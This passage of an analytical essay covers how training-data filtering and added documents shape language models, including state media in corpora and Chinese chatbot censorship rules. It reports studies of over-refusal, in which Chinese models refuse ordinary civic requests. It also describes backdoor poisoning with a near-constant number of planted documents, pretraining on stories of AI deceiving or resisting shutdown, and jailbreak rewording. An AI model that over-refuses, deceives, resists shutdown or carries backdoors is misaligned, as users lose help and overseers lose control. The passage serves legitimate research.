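Other governments' news also reaches training corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 118 million state media articles in 114 languages in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. The paper defines state media as outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. This includes both editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT.

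In the English corpus, controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. This looks like a flood of government news, but multiplying these figures by state media's share of all English pages gives a different picture:

| Share of English web pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

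Controlled outlets' share of the corpus grew only a little, while independent outlets almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change in 2024 to publishers who told crawlers to stay away. Controlled outlets published more at times, and their pages more than doubled around 2016. But the recent shift is mostly selective removal by publishers who presumably wanted to protect their work and didn't care how this would change the balance of news in a corpus.

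These figures apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. That matters most for the US government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, which were classified as independent in 2024 and as controlled in 2025. With the 2022 classification, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent. A share of news pages would be more informative than a share of all pages, but Li and colleagues did not calculate one.

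State media make up much more of the corpus in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages, 8.3 per cent of Turkmen pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian pages. Controlled outlets account for 58.5 per cent of the Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the corpus. A high share doesn't always mean government control. State media also supply 7.7 per cent of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, all of them from independent outlets.

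For Chinese, Li and colleagues found a share of 0.2 per cent, about an eighth of the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora, and Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared.

Li and colleagues also tested models that could look up state media while answering. On questions about disputed territories, articles from a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims. Removing such articles from the training corpus wouldn't prevent this in a model with a search tool.

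### Why nonsense does little harm

Cheerful posts may distract human readers, but that doesn't show that irrelevant text can drown out the rest of a training corpus. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested an extreme case by adding two kinds of junk to 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text. One was made-up words in random order. The other was extra web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample.

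They trained models of different sizes on these mixtures and measured how well each predicted normal text. Both kinds of junk made the smallest model, with 15 million weights, worse, but harmed larger models much less. With random words, the larger models came close to the performance of models trained without junk. With shuffled pages, a model with 330 million weights did better than one trained on the original sample alone after about 11 billion tokens. The model given the most shuffled text did not, but it was still improving when the researchers stopped training.

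Shuffled text can help because it still shows which words occur together. If someone shuffles "The capital of France is Paris", "France" and "Paris" still appear in the same document. A large model also seems to learn to distinguish junk from normal text. The model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage only at the first token of a document, where there was no earlier text to indicate which kind would follow.

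Mohri and colleagues show with a simple mathematical model why size matters. Suppose the training data contains several unrelated patterns, some useful and some junk, and the model has room for only r of them. If the patterns' strengths, from largest to smallest, are s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the lowest error the model can reach is

error = unavoidable noise + the sum of s² for every pattern after the first r

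If three patterns have strengths of 5, 3 and 1, the avoidable error is 1² = 1 when there is room for two of them and zero when there is room for all three. In this model, junk does harm only when it takes up space that useful patterns need.

Training on junk still uses computing power, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has less left for everything else. Mohri and colleagues found the same trade-off for ordinary quality filters. Given enough training, large models did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions. But the researchers estimate that reaching this point with the whole of Common Crawl would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest training run they cite. For now, developers still have good reason to remove junk.

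Random words are a poor substitute for the posts Chinese officials write, which are fluent and have a message. A model trained on thousands of tributes to war heroes would presumably learn to praise war heroes. But it would also be trained on any posts about a riot that remained in the corpus, so distraction should work poorly on a large model unless censors also delete those posts. Nobody seems to have tested this with realistic posts.

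False text that looks like good text is more worrying. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital if enough documents say "The capital of France is Copenhagen". They did not train a model on such documents, but they looked for false text in Common Crawl. For a set of astronomy questions, they found an average of 2.03 documents per question that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. Governments have little reason to mislead anyone about astronomy, so the ratio could be much worse for politics. Scripted news is hard for a model to separate from other news because it is fluent and appears on the same sites. Its consistent wording also makes it easy to learn.

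### When developers add documents on purpose

Developers have also tried flooding their own training data to make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that adding false information about dangerous biology would protect a model better than filtering alone. They had Claude write two versions of their collection of specialised papers. One contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text drastically and repeatedly brought in school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the data for the final phase of training.

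O'Brien and colleagues found that training on the false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering, though it seemed to make the models slightly slower to relearn the subject during fine-tuning. The filtered models often scored higher on questions about dangerous biology after this training. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. They also think that changing each paper separately failed to teach any coherent false belief, since one document's errors didn't support another's.

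In another experiment, adding documents worked much better than filtering. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about badly behaved AI. They generated millions of documents, including news stories, research papers and film plots, in which an AI system faces a difficult choice. In one set, the system does what its developers would want. In the other, it deceives them, seeks power or avoids being shut down. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on ordinary web text, with about 1 per cent of the training data coming from one set or the other.

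They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one acceptable and one harmful action. The added documents covered situations from some of these questions but not from the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any post-training:

| Training data | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
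| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering removed over 9 per cent of the pretraining documents and achieved much less than adding 1 per cent of new text. Doing both worked about as well as adding documents alone. The advantage also held in situations that the new documents didn't cover, so the models weren't just remembering particular answers.

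A model guessing at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent is weak evidence that web text had given it bad tendencies. It may have had no strong tendency either way until the added documents gave it one. The questions also test which of two written options a model picks, which may differ from what it does when carrying out a task.

Some of the effect lasted after the models went through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a behaviour out of a model that has already learned to represent it clearly.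 Flooding a corpus with bad examples may therefore affect the finished model differently from the model before post-training.

Adding the documents only in the last 10 per cent of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this on an existing model. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points.

Two differences could explain why this worked and the false biology didn't. First, Tice and colleagues wrote roughly 2,800 documents for each situation, all showing the AI system making the same kind of choice, whereas the biology papers were each wrong in their own way. Second, their documents only had to shift a general tendency, while false biology has to displace particular facts, a distinction O'Brien and colleagues drew. If the second difference matters more, developers should filter out dangerous knowledge and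 use added text to shape behaviour.

Researchers could test which difference matters using a harmless, invented subject, such as the history of a fictional town. They would first train a model on the correct history, then train one copy on 1,000 documents that repeat the same false date and another copy on 1,000 documents with different false dates. If only the first copy gave the wrong date, consistency would be the more likely explanation. If both still gave the correct date, facts would seem to be harder to displace than tendencies.

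### When a few documents are enough

In the examples so far, the added text made up a noticeable share of the training data, but an attacker may need much less. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and found that the number of planted documents needed to create a backdoor hardly changed. In the largest corpus, the planted documents therefore worked at less than a fortieth of the share needed in the smallest.

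Souly and colleagues found that larger corpora were no safer from backdoors, although researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus. This result probably doesn't apply to political opinions. A backdoor can rely on a trigger that appears almost nowhere else, so no other text contradicts the planted documents. But a government that wants to change a model's answers about its leader has to compete with everything else people have written about him.

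### Checking a corpus for flooding

Someone assessing a corpus can start by looking for shared phrasing. With a collection of known scripts, they can repeat the five-word comparison for each topic and use neutral subjects, such as football, as a baseline. Removing duplicates beforehand isn't enough. CulturaX still contained 3.1 million matches after deduplication, because official passages often share a page with other text. Without known scripts, an assessor can search for long phrases that recur on unrelated sites, though this will also find many copyright notices.

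Another check is to measure how much of the text on a subject comes from a few sources. This works best in smaller languages, where a handful of outlets can supply a large share of the training text. An assessor should count controlled and independent outlets separately, then compare the figures with earlier crawls to see whether the controlled outlets have grown or the independent ones have dropped out. The results also depend on which crawl is checked. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, the match rate in one of the five collections that make up CulturaX was 2.1 per cent, well above the average.

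Counting sources can't replace searching for phrases. Removing every known government and news site from the Chinese part of CulturaX would have left in about 88 per cent of the matching documents. It would also have removed much ordinary news, including some text that might have balanced the official version.

An assessor who has the finished model but not the corpus can compare its answers in different languages, as Waight and colleagues did. The assessor should translate the answers so that judges can't tell which language each came from, and include questions about other countries as a control. A large gap is a reason to look more closely at the training data, but a small one can be misleading. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had a fairly small gap on questions about China because its English answers were already strongly favourable to the government; judges rated its Chinese answer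 more favourable 59 per cent of the time. An assessor should therefore also compare the model with others in the same language. A company could also eliminate the gap by having its model translate every question into English first, without changing what the model had learned from official text.

These checks will probably miss a small number of planted documents, which may share no wording with known scripts and may come from any site. To measure the effect of a larger flood, a developer can train two small models, one without the documents that match official scripts and one without an equal number of randomly chosen documents on the same subjects. If the first model's answers to questions in Chinese are clearly less favourable to the government than the second's, the official wording was affecting the second model's answers.

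## Checking whether a censorship rule keeps its target inside a chatbot

Companies that offer chatbots to the public in China must remove barred text from the training data and make the finished model refuse certain questions. Here state censorship and data filtering are the same activity, so researchers can check whether a censorship rule keeps its target when a company builds it into a model. A chatbot with the same target as the social media censors of the early 2010s would refuse to help organise a march but would help a user write a complaint.

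### What Chinese rules bar

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, set the basic rules. They bar content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". A company is responsible for what its chatbot writes, as if it had produced the text itself. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model with further training and report the matter to the authorities. The measures don't cover models that a company or university never offers to the public.

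Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. The capacity for social mobilization, which resembles collective-action potential, only determines which services need an assessment. The list of barred content is far broader and includes material that harms the nation's image, which an essay can do without prompting anyone to protest. A company that applied the list literally would bar a lot of criticism that censors used to leave online.

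The details are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Only a few are political, and others include age discrimination, copyright infringement and defamation. The political ones still matter a great deal. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out in a note to its translation of a draft companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

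A catalogue of Chinese standards lists the main standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), as "recommended". In practice, companies probably have little choice but to follow it, because it is meant to support the registration they need before launching.

### How much barred text can stay in

Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or an existing dataset, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5 per cent of the content falls under any of 29 of the listed risks, the company may not collect from that source. It must repeat the check after collection. If 60 of a website's 1,000 pages are barred, the company therefore has to exclude the other 940 too, which gives the rule a precision of 6 per cent. If only 40 are barred, the website passes and the company must filter its pages individually.

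The standard also sets tests for the filtered data and the finished model:

| What is tested | Minimum sample | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% free of them |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | at least 90% free of them |
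| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

In the check by people, up to 4 per cent of the sample can contain barred content:

4,000 × 0.04 = 160 items

Suppose 3 per cent of a corpus of 100 million documents are barred. A random sample of 4,000 would contain about 120 barred documents, give or take 11 (one standard deviation). The sample would fail only if it contained at least 161, which would almost never happen. The limit is generous, because the company would almost always pass with 3 million barred documents in its corpus. If 5 per cent of the documents were barred, the sample would contain about 200 of them and the company would pass only about once in 500 attempts, so the sample is large enough to enforce the limit.

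The check by people is more informative than the software check, even though its sample is far smaller and the software check's 2 per cent limit looks stricter. Software counts only the barred documents it detects. If it detects 60 per cent of them and raises no false alarms, it will report 1.8 per cent in a corpus where the true share is 3 per cent, and the company will pass. A company that filters and checks with the same classifier will find almost nothing, because it has already removed everything the classifier can detect.

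Limits like these wouldn't keep a subject out of a model. In the earlier example of a filter with 99 per cent recall, the target domain made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus before filtering. The Chinese standard would allow 40 times that share after filtering. A model trained on 3 million barred documents would learn much of what they contain, so the authorities have to rely mainly on tests of the finished model.

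Two other rules affect the mix of sources. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) requires a company that uses foreign data to combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same batch. This probably adds some state-coordinated media to the corpus, because official wording is common in Chinese web text about politics. Each source must also supply at least 1 per cent of the data of its type, such as text in one language. If every website counted as a source, all the Chinese text would have to come from 100 websites or fewer. Developers presumably count a whole web crawl as one source, which would also make the 5 per cent rule much easier to meet.

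National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier version of the rules, was more closely linked to the Great Firewall. It prohibited companies from training on any information blocked under China's cybersecurity rules, which would have excluded all of Chinese Wikipedia, including its harmless articles. The 2025 standard has no such clause.

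A company fails the refusal tests if its model refuses too little, or if it won't answer ordinary questions about China's political system, history or heroes. This ought to limit over-removal. But the 2024 document lets companies assess themselves using questions they have collected, and the standard requires refusal only for questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to draw out barred content. A company can pass by using clear examples of questions to refuse and questions to answer, while its model refuses most of the questions in between.

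### Refusals by Chinese and other models

To see what companies had done under these rules, Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics (*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, 2026). The questions covered events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Pan and Xu tested some models in 2023 and others in 2025, and asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

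When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused far more often:

| Chinese model | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |

The other five models, from OpenAI and Meta, refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the questions. Pan and Xu also counted completely wrong answers, which DeepSeek gave about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. A user who knows nothing about Liu would learn more from a refusal, which at least suggests there is something to look up.

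To check whether Chinese models are just less capable or more cautious in general, Pan and Xu looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that a user could find on Baidu. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on these, so general weakness or caution can't explain most of the gap on more sensitive questions.

The overall refusal rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a wider range of subjects between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent of requests in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese, compared with 3.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek looks more open if only these totals are compared, but the subjects it refused most were sensitive Chinese ones, such as the persecution of intellectuals.

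Refusals are also hard to count. Pan and Xu looked for short answers containing phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know", but "I do not know" could be a true answer from a model that had never learned about a dissident. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports the same problem with questions about political figures, where some answers counted as refusals only because they contained a statement of not knowing the person.

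We can't tell from Pan and Xu's questions what the models' censorship targets. They chose most of the questions because the Chinese government had censored the subject, so a question about a protest may differ from one about a policy in many ways at once. They also compiled the list in June 2023, before the interim measures existed.

### Changing only the country

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by writing requests that differed in one respect at a time. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small models whose weights are public, one from each country.

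Each request came from an "ordinary citizen" and concerned one of 18 subjects, such as a pension reform. The researchers varied three features:

- **Place.** The user wrote about Chengdu and Xi'an, about Paris and Toulouse, or about the invented towns of Ashford and Northgate.
- **Position.** The user supported or opposed the policy.
- **Organising.** The user wanted help to bring others together for something peaceful and lawful, such as a petition, strike or public meeting, or wanted help with research and writing to do alone.

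This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 18 = 216 political requests per model. Another 12 requests concerned non-political activities, such as a charity book drive. Within each set, the versions for different places differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Two AI reviewers labelled the answers. Two people checked 480 of them, and their labels closely matched those of the AI reviewers.

The place had the largest effect by far:

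| Share refused, in English | China | Foreign country | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi offered a detailed plan when a user asked for help with a petition in a Canadian city, but refused and directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. It could evidently explain how to organise a petition, so missing knowledge can't explain the refusal. Filtering training data by subject can't restrict the use of knowledge in only one country, because removing texts on organising would have made Kimi worse at helping in Canada too.

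### Organising and opposing

Averaged over the three kinds of place, the Chinese models refused these shares of requests:

| | Supports the government's policy | Opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Organises nobody | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Helps people organise | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Organising raised refusal by 30.1 points among supporters and 24.0 among opponents, an average of 27. Opposition raised it by an average of 15. Chinese models were therefore more likely to refuse a supporter who wanted to hold a rally than an opponent who wanted to write something alone, which resembles what King and colleagues found on social media. A general reluctance to help with group activities explains only part of the effect of organising, because the increase was just 8 points for non-political activities.

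The target is also wider in the chatbot. In King and colleagues' experiment, taking the government's side made almost no difference, whereas here opposition by itself clearly raises refusal. This opposition was mild, because users objected to a policy and none questioned the Party's right to rule, which Shao found to be the more sensitive kind of criticism. A direct challenge to the Party might raise refusal by much more than 15 points.

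The 42 per cent refusal rate for criticism that organised nobody is the clearest sign of over-removal, and it understates what happens with requests about China. It averages over places, and the models refused far less often when the place was foreign or invented. For China alone, the four types of request averaged 86.1 per cent. Even if the models had refused every request of the other three types, they must have refused at least

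4 × 86.1 − 300 = 44.4 per cent

of solitary criticism, and the true figure is probably a good deal higher.

Most of the models can tell criticism from organising when asked to, so inability is an unlikely explanation for the 42 per cent. Liu and colleagues gave the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to label how far each involved organising others. Three models labelled every item, and they correctly labelled 95.2 per cent of the criticism as involving no organising. Doubao declined to label 62 of 432 items, nearly all of them about organising in China. The test doesn't prove that the models could make the distinction reliably while also deciding whether to help, and it used requests in Chinese, whereas the 42 per cent comes from requests in English.

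### What a count of refusals misses

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. Organising raised refusal by 29 points, almost the same as in English. But the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20.

Part of the reason is that the models evaded more questions instead of refusing them. They sent users to official channels or surrounded a little help with so many warnings that it was useless. Such answers made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting them as failures to help widens the gap between China and other countries in Chinese, though it remains smaller than the gap in English. Pan and Xu's method counts only short answers as refusals, so it would miss most long evasions. It would catch some as inaccurate, such as an answer about internet censorship that never mentioned the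 Great Firewall.

Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how helpful these models are in Chinese. A company also has a reason to prefer evasion to refusal, because a user who gets a polite paragraph about official channels may not notice that the model didn't answer the question.

Strict refusal also often did not last. In a separate test, automated rewording got the Chinese models to comply with 74.5 per cent of the English requests they had at first refused.

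### A weak difference overall

The comparison between countries is much less clear when it covers harmful requests in general. Liu and colleagues took 58 requests for help with things like rigging elections or suppressing opponents, and matched them with 58 non-political requests of similar severity, such as help with computer crime. If Chinese models are especially strict about politics, they should exceed American models by more on the political requests:

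(Chinese − American refusal, political) − (Chinese − American refusal, non-political) = 18.4 points

With only eight models, this could easily be chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about 17 of them produce a difference at least this large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models, reduces the difference to −0.9 points. The comparison is weak evidence about whether Chinese models are stricter on politics in general. The evidence for a specific target comes from giving the same model different requests.

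American models show a similar but smaller pattern. They refused 15.0 per cent of requests to organise people and 0.5 per cent of other requests, and almost all their refusals concerned China. Liu and colleagues' estimates imply that American models refused about 8 per cent of supporters and 22 per cent of opponents who wanted to organise people, but hardly anyone who only wanted to write. In this respect, American models are closer than Chinese ones to the rule King and colleagues inferred from deleted posts, because they rarely refuse criticism unless it organises people.

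The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found something similar when it tested ten commercial models. According to Fortune (2026), the board sent identical political requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five with permissive ones. Although it ran the tests from Australia, American models sometimes behaved as if the restrictive countries' laws applied to the user.

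### Why Chinese models refuse so much

Liu and colleagues consider three explanations for why Chinese models refuse so broadly: companies' fear of penalties, spillover from safety training, and the training data. Their experiment can't distinguish between them, but other evidence makes some more plausible than others.

A company that fears penalties will refuse whenever

chance that an answer leads to a penalty × size of the penalty > value of giving the answer

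Suppose an ordinary answer is worth 0.01 yuan to the company (an invented figure) and the penalty is 500,000 yuan. Refusing then makes more financial sense than answering if the chance of a penalty is more than 1 in 50 million. Almost any question about Chinese politics might carry that much risk, whether or not it involves organising. The same imbalance can lead platforms to delete too much, which lawyers call collateral censorship.

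Chinese AI companies face real regulatory pressure. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the internet regulator had companies change their models. BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the technology company 360 improved its blocking of political and pornographic content. Under the 2024 document, at least three senior people, including the company's legal representative, must sign a self-assessment, so the regulator knows whom to blame. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study released before the interim measures took effect, refused to answer least often. But this is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference.

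Some apparent over-removal may also be compliance with the rules. Refusing solitary criticism goes beyond the target that King and colleagues found, but a company could argue that such criticism harms the nation's image, which the rules prohibit. That defence is weaker for a complaint about pensions or the minimum wage, because the standard requires models to answer any prompt that isn't obviously extreme or obviously seeking prohibited content.

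Safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests could also make it wary of anything that resembles them. This might explain why American companies' models, which are not built to Chinese rules, hesitate over protests in China. They may have learned that organising there can put the user in danger. But general wariness doesn't explain why Chinese models treat a pension protest in Xi'an so differently from one in Toulouse, or why this gap is nearly three times as large as in American models.

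Training data could make models from different countries refuse at different rates, because text about protests in China often mentions bans and arrests, and official text condemns the protests. Pan and Xu argue that this is not the main cause. If it were, models should refuse much more in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was small compared with the difference between Chinese models and others. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Waight and colleagues found that training on Chinese scripts also changes a model's answers in other languages. Still, American models also train on a lot of Chinese text and refuse far less, so the data alone probably can't explain the size of the gap.

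Fear of penalties fits the evidence best, but the other two probably contribute. Researchers could test this on a Chinese model with public weights by running the same requests at three stages: after pretraining, after post-training, and on the company's own service. At the first stage, they would have to measure how likely the model is to continue a request with a refusal or with help. If the gap between China and other countries is already there, the training data at least partly caused it. If the gap appears after post-training, the company trained it into the model, deliberately or by accident. If it appears only on the company's service, it comes from a filter outside the model, which anyone who downloads the model can avoid.

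## Counting what removal costs the remover

Chinese AI companies have to remove barred text from their training data and also teach the finished model to refuse questions about it. These two requirements may work against each other. In 2025 two research teams found that models trained on a smaller amount of harmful text were harder to make safe afterwards. If that holds generally, a developer loses something useful both when a filter removes harmless documents by mistake and when it removes harmful ones as intended.

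### Adding an offensive forum to the training data

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model write less of it but also made it worse at recognising such text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this loss matters once a developer tries to control the model. They started with C4, the web corpus cleaned with a list of obscene words, and added text from the anonymous forum 4chan, which they treated as almost entirely toxic. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so no model lost any clean text, and raised 4chan's share of the mixture from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five. For each mixture, they trained two models with about a billion weights each.

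They then tried several ways of making the models less offensive. Steering worked best. It identifies directions in a model's internal activity that separate toxic text from harmless text, then pushes the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The table gives these scores for prompts about minority groups, and the models' error in predicting ordinary web text, which shows how much each treatment damaged them.

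| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, C4 only | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

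Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic after every treatment. When 4chan made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, toxicity under steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the clean model.

The steering rows slightly overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because steering at the same strength damaged it more. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one (errors of 2.85 and 2.88), and at those settings the 4chan model's toxicity score is 8.2 and the clean model's is 19.8. On a second set of prompts, the same comparison gives 14.3 and 13.3, so the advantage disappears. It returns with gentler steering, where the 4chan model reached a score of 20.1 on those prompts with an error of 2.65, while the clean model reached 20.4 with an error of 2.72.

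Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the search succeeded on 38.5 per cent of requests to the 4chan model and 46 per cent of requests to the clean one. The difference is 15 requests out of 200, which could be due to chance.

### Why a model may need to recognise what it should avoid

The explanation Li and colleagues propose is geometric. A model represents many more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

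entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

Here each v is a direction of length 1. Two directions at right angles score 0, and two at 60 degrees score 0.5. If toxicity and some harmless concept are 60 degrees apart, pushing the model away from toxicity also shifts the harmless concept half as much. A developer can then push only a little before the model starts to write badly.

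The researchers tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions. Some overlap was unavoidable, since the average entanglement can't fall below √((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)), or 0.43. Groups of patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped heavily with the others, but their entanglement dropped towards the average as the researchers added examples.

The evidence from the larger models was only indirect. It came from simple classifiers trained to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on the most 4chan text. But that model had more heads where the classifiers were very accurate, which matters because steering acts only on the 30 heads where they are most accurate.

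### Training only on the safest pages

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and removed harmful text. The researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of them. All the models then went through post-training that included refusals, after which almost none of them complied with harmful requests. Differences between the models appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned them on school maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals even though it is unrelated to safety.

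| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages scored 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

The rewriting kept the facts but changed the setting. For example, an online gallery page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.

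The penalty for filtering here is 5 percentage points, and it comes from an extremely broad filter that keeps only pages scored 0. This also removes mildly sensitive pages, which probably include many where people discuss something harmful in a responsible way. The much larger gains further down the table come from text written to teach good behaviour, so they don't show that a developer should leave harmful pages as they are.

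*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, has a similar limit. It compared models given the rewritten pages and refusals from the start of training, after 20 per cent of it, after 60 per cent, or never. Before post-training, and with an ordinary method of generating text, the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. It also answered 6.0 per cent of trivia questions correctly, against 12.7 per cent for the model given the extra material from the start. None of the four schedules included the original harmful pages, so the experiment shows that safe text alone is worse than safe text with the added material, but not whether it is worse than unfiltered text.

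### Removing knowledge and removing dispositions

Filters on scientific knowledge seem to have different effects. The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built did no visible harm to other abilities. They suggest that a model needs to recognise propensities, such as toxicity, in order to avoid them, but that this doesn't apply to precise knowledge, which a developer can keep out by removing the few documents that contain it. This implies that propensities come from so many kinds of text that removing the worst examples still leaves plenty to learn from.

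Their own models can't show whether a knowledge filter makes refusal harder, because they measured what the models knew and never trained them to follow instructions or to refuse. The closest thing to a direct test is the refusal training that Rathi and Radford gave their models trained without medical data, which they repeated three times.

Token removal doubled how often the model declined health questions, but the model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. With loss masking, the model declined health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. So knowledge filters can also harm a model by making it refuse ordinary requests.

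Rathi and Radford think a filtered model refuses by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would explain why toxicity is different, since an insult consists mostly of words the model has seen in harmless sentences. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and found that filtered models could still tell medical words from others nearly as well as unfiltered ones, and that the gap narrowed as models grew. Document filtering may do worse because it leaves scattered medical words in the documents it keeps, which makes familiar words harder to tell from unfamiliar ones.

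### Results that cross the line

Tice and colleagues found that, before post-training, removing text about AI from the training data cut harmful choices from 45 to 31 per cent when models were asked to act as an AI system. This suggests that filtering can change dispositions. But the filtered model also scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy in a personality questionnaire. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the filtered model having learned little about how an AI system should behave, which would move its answers towards chance.

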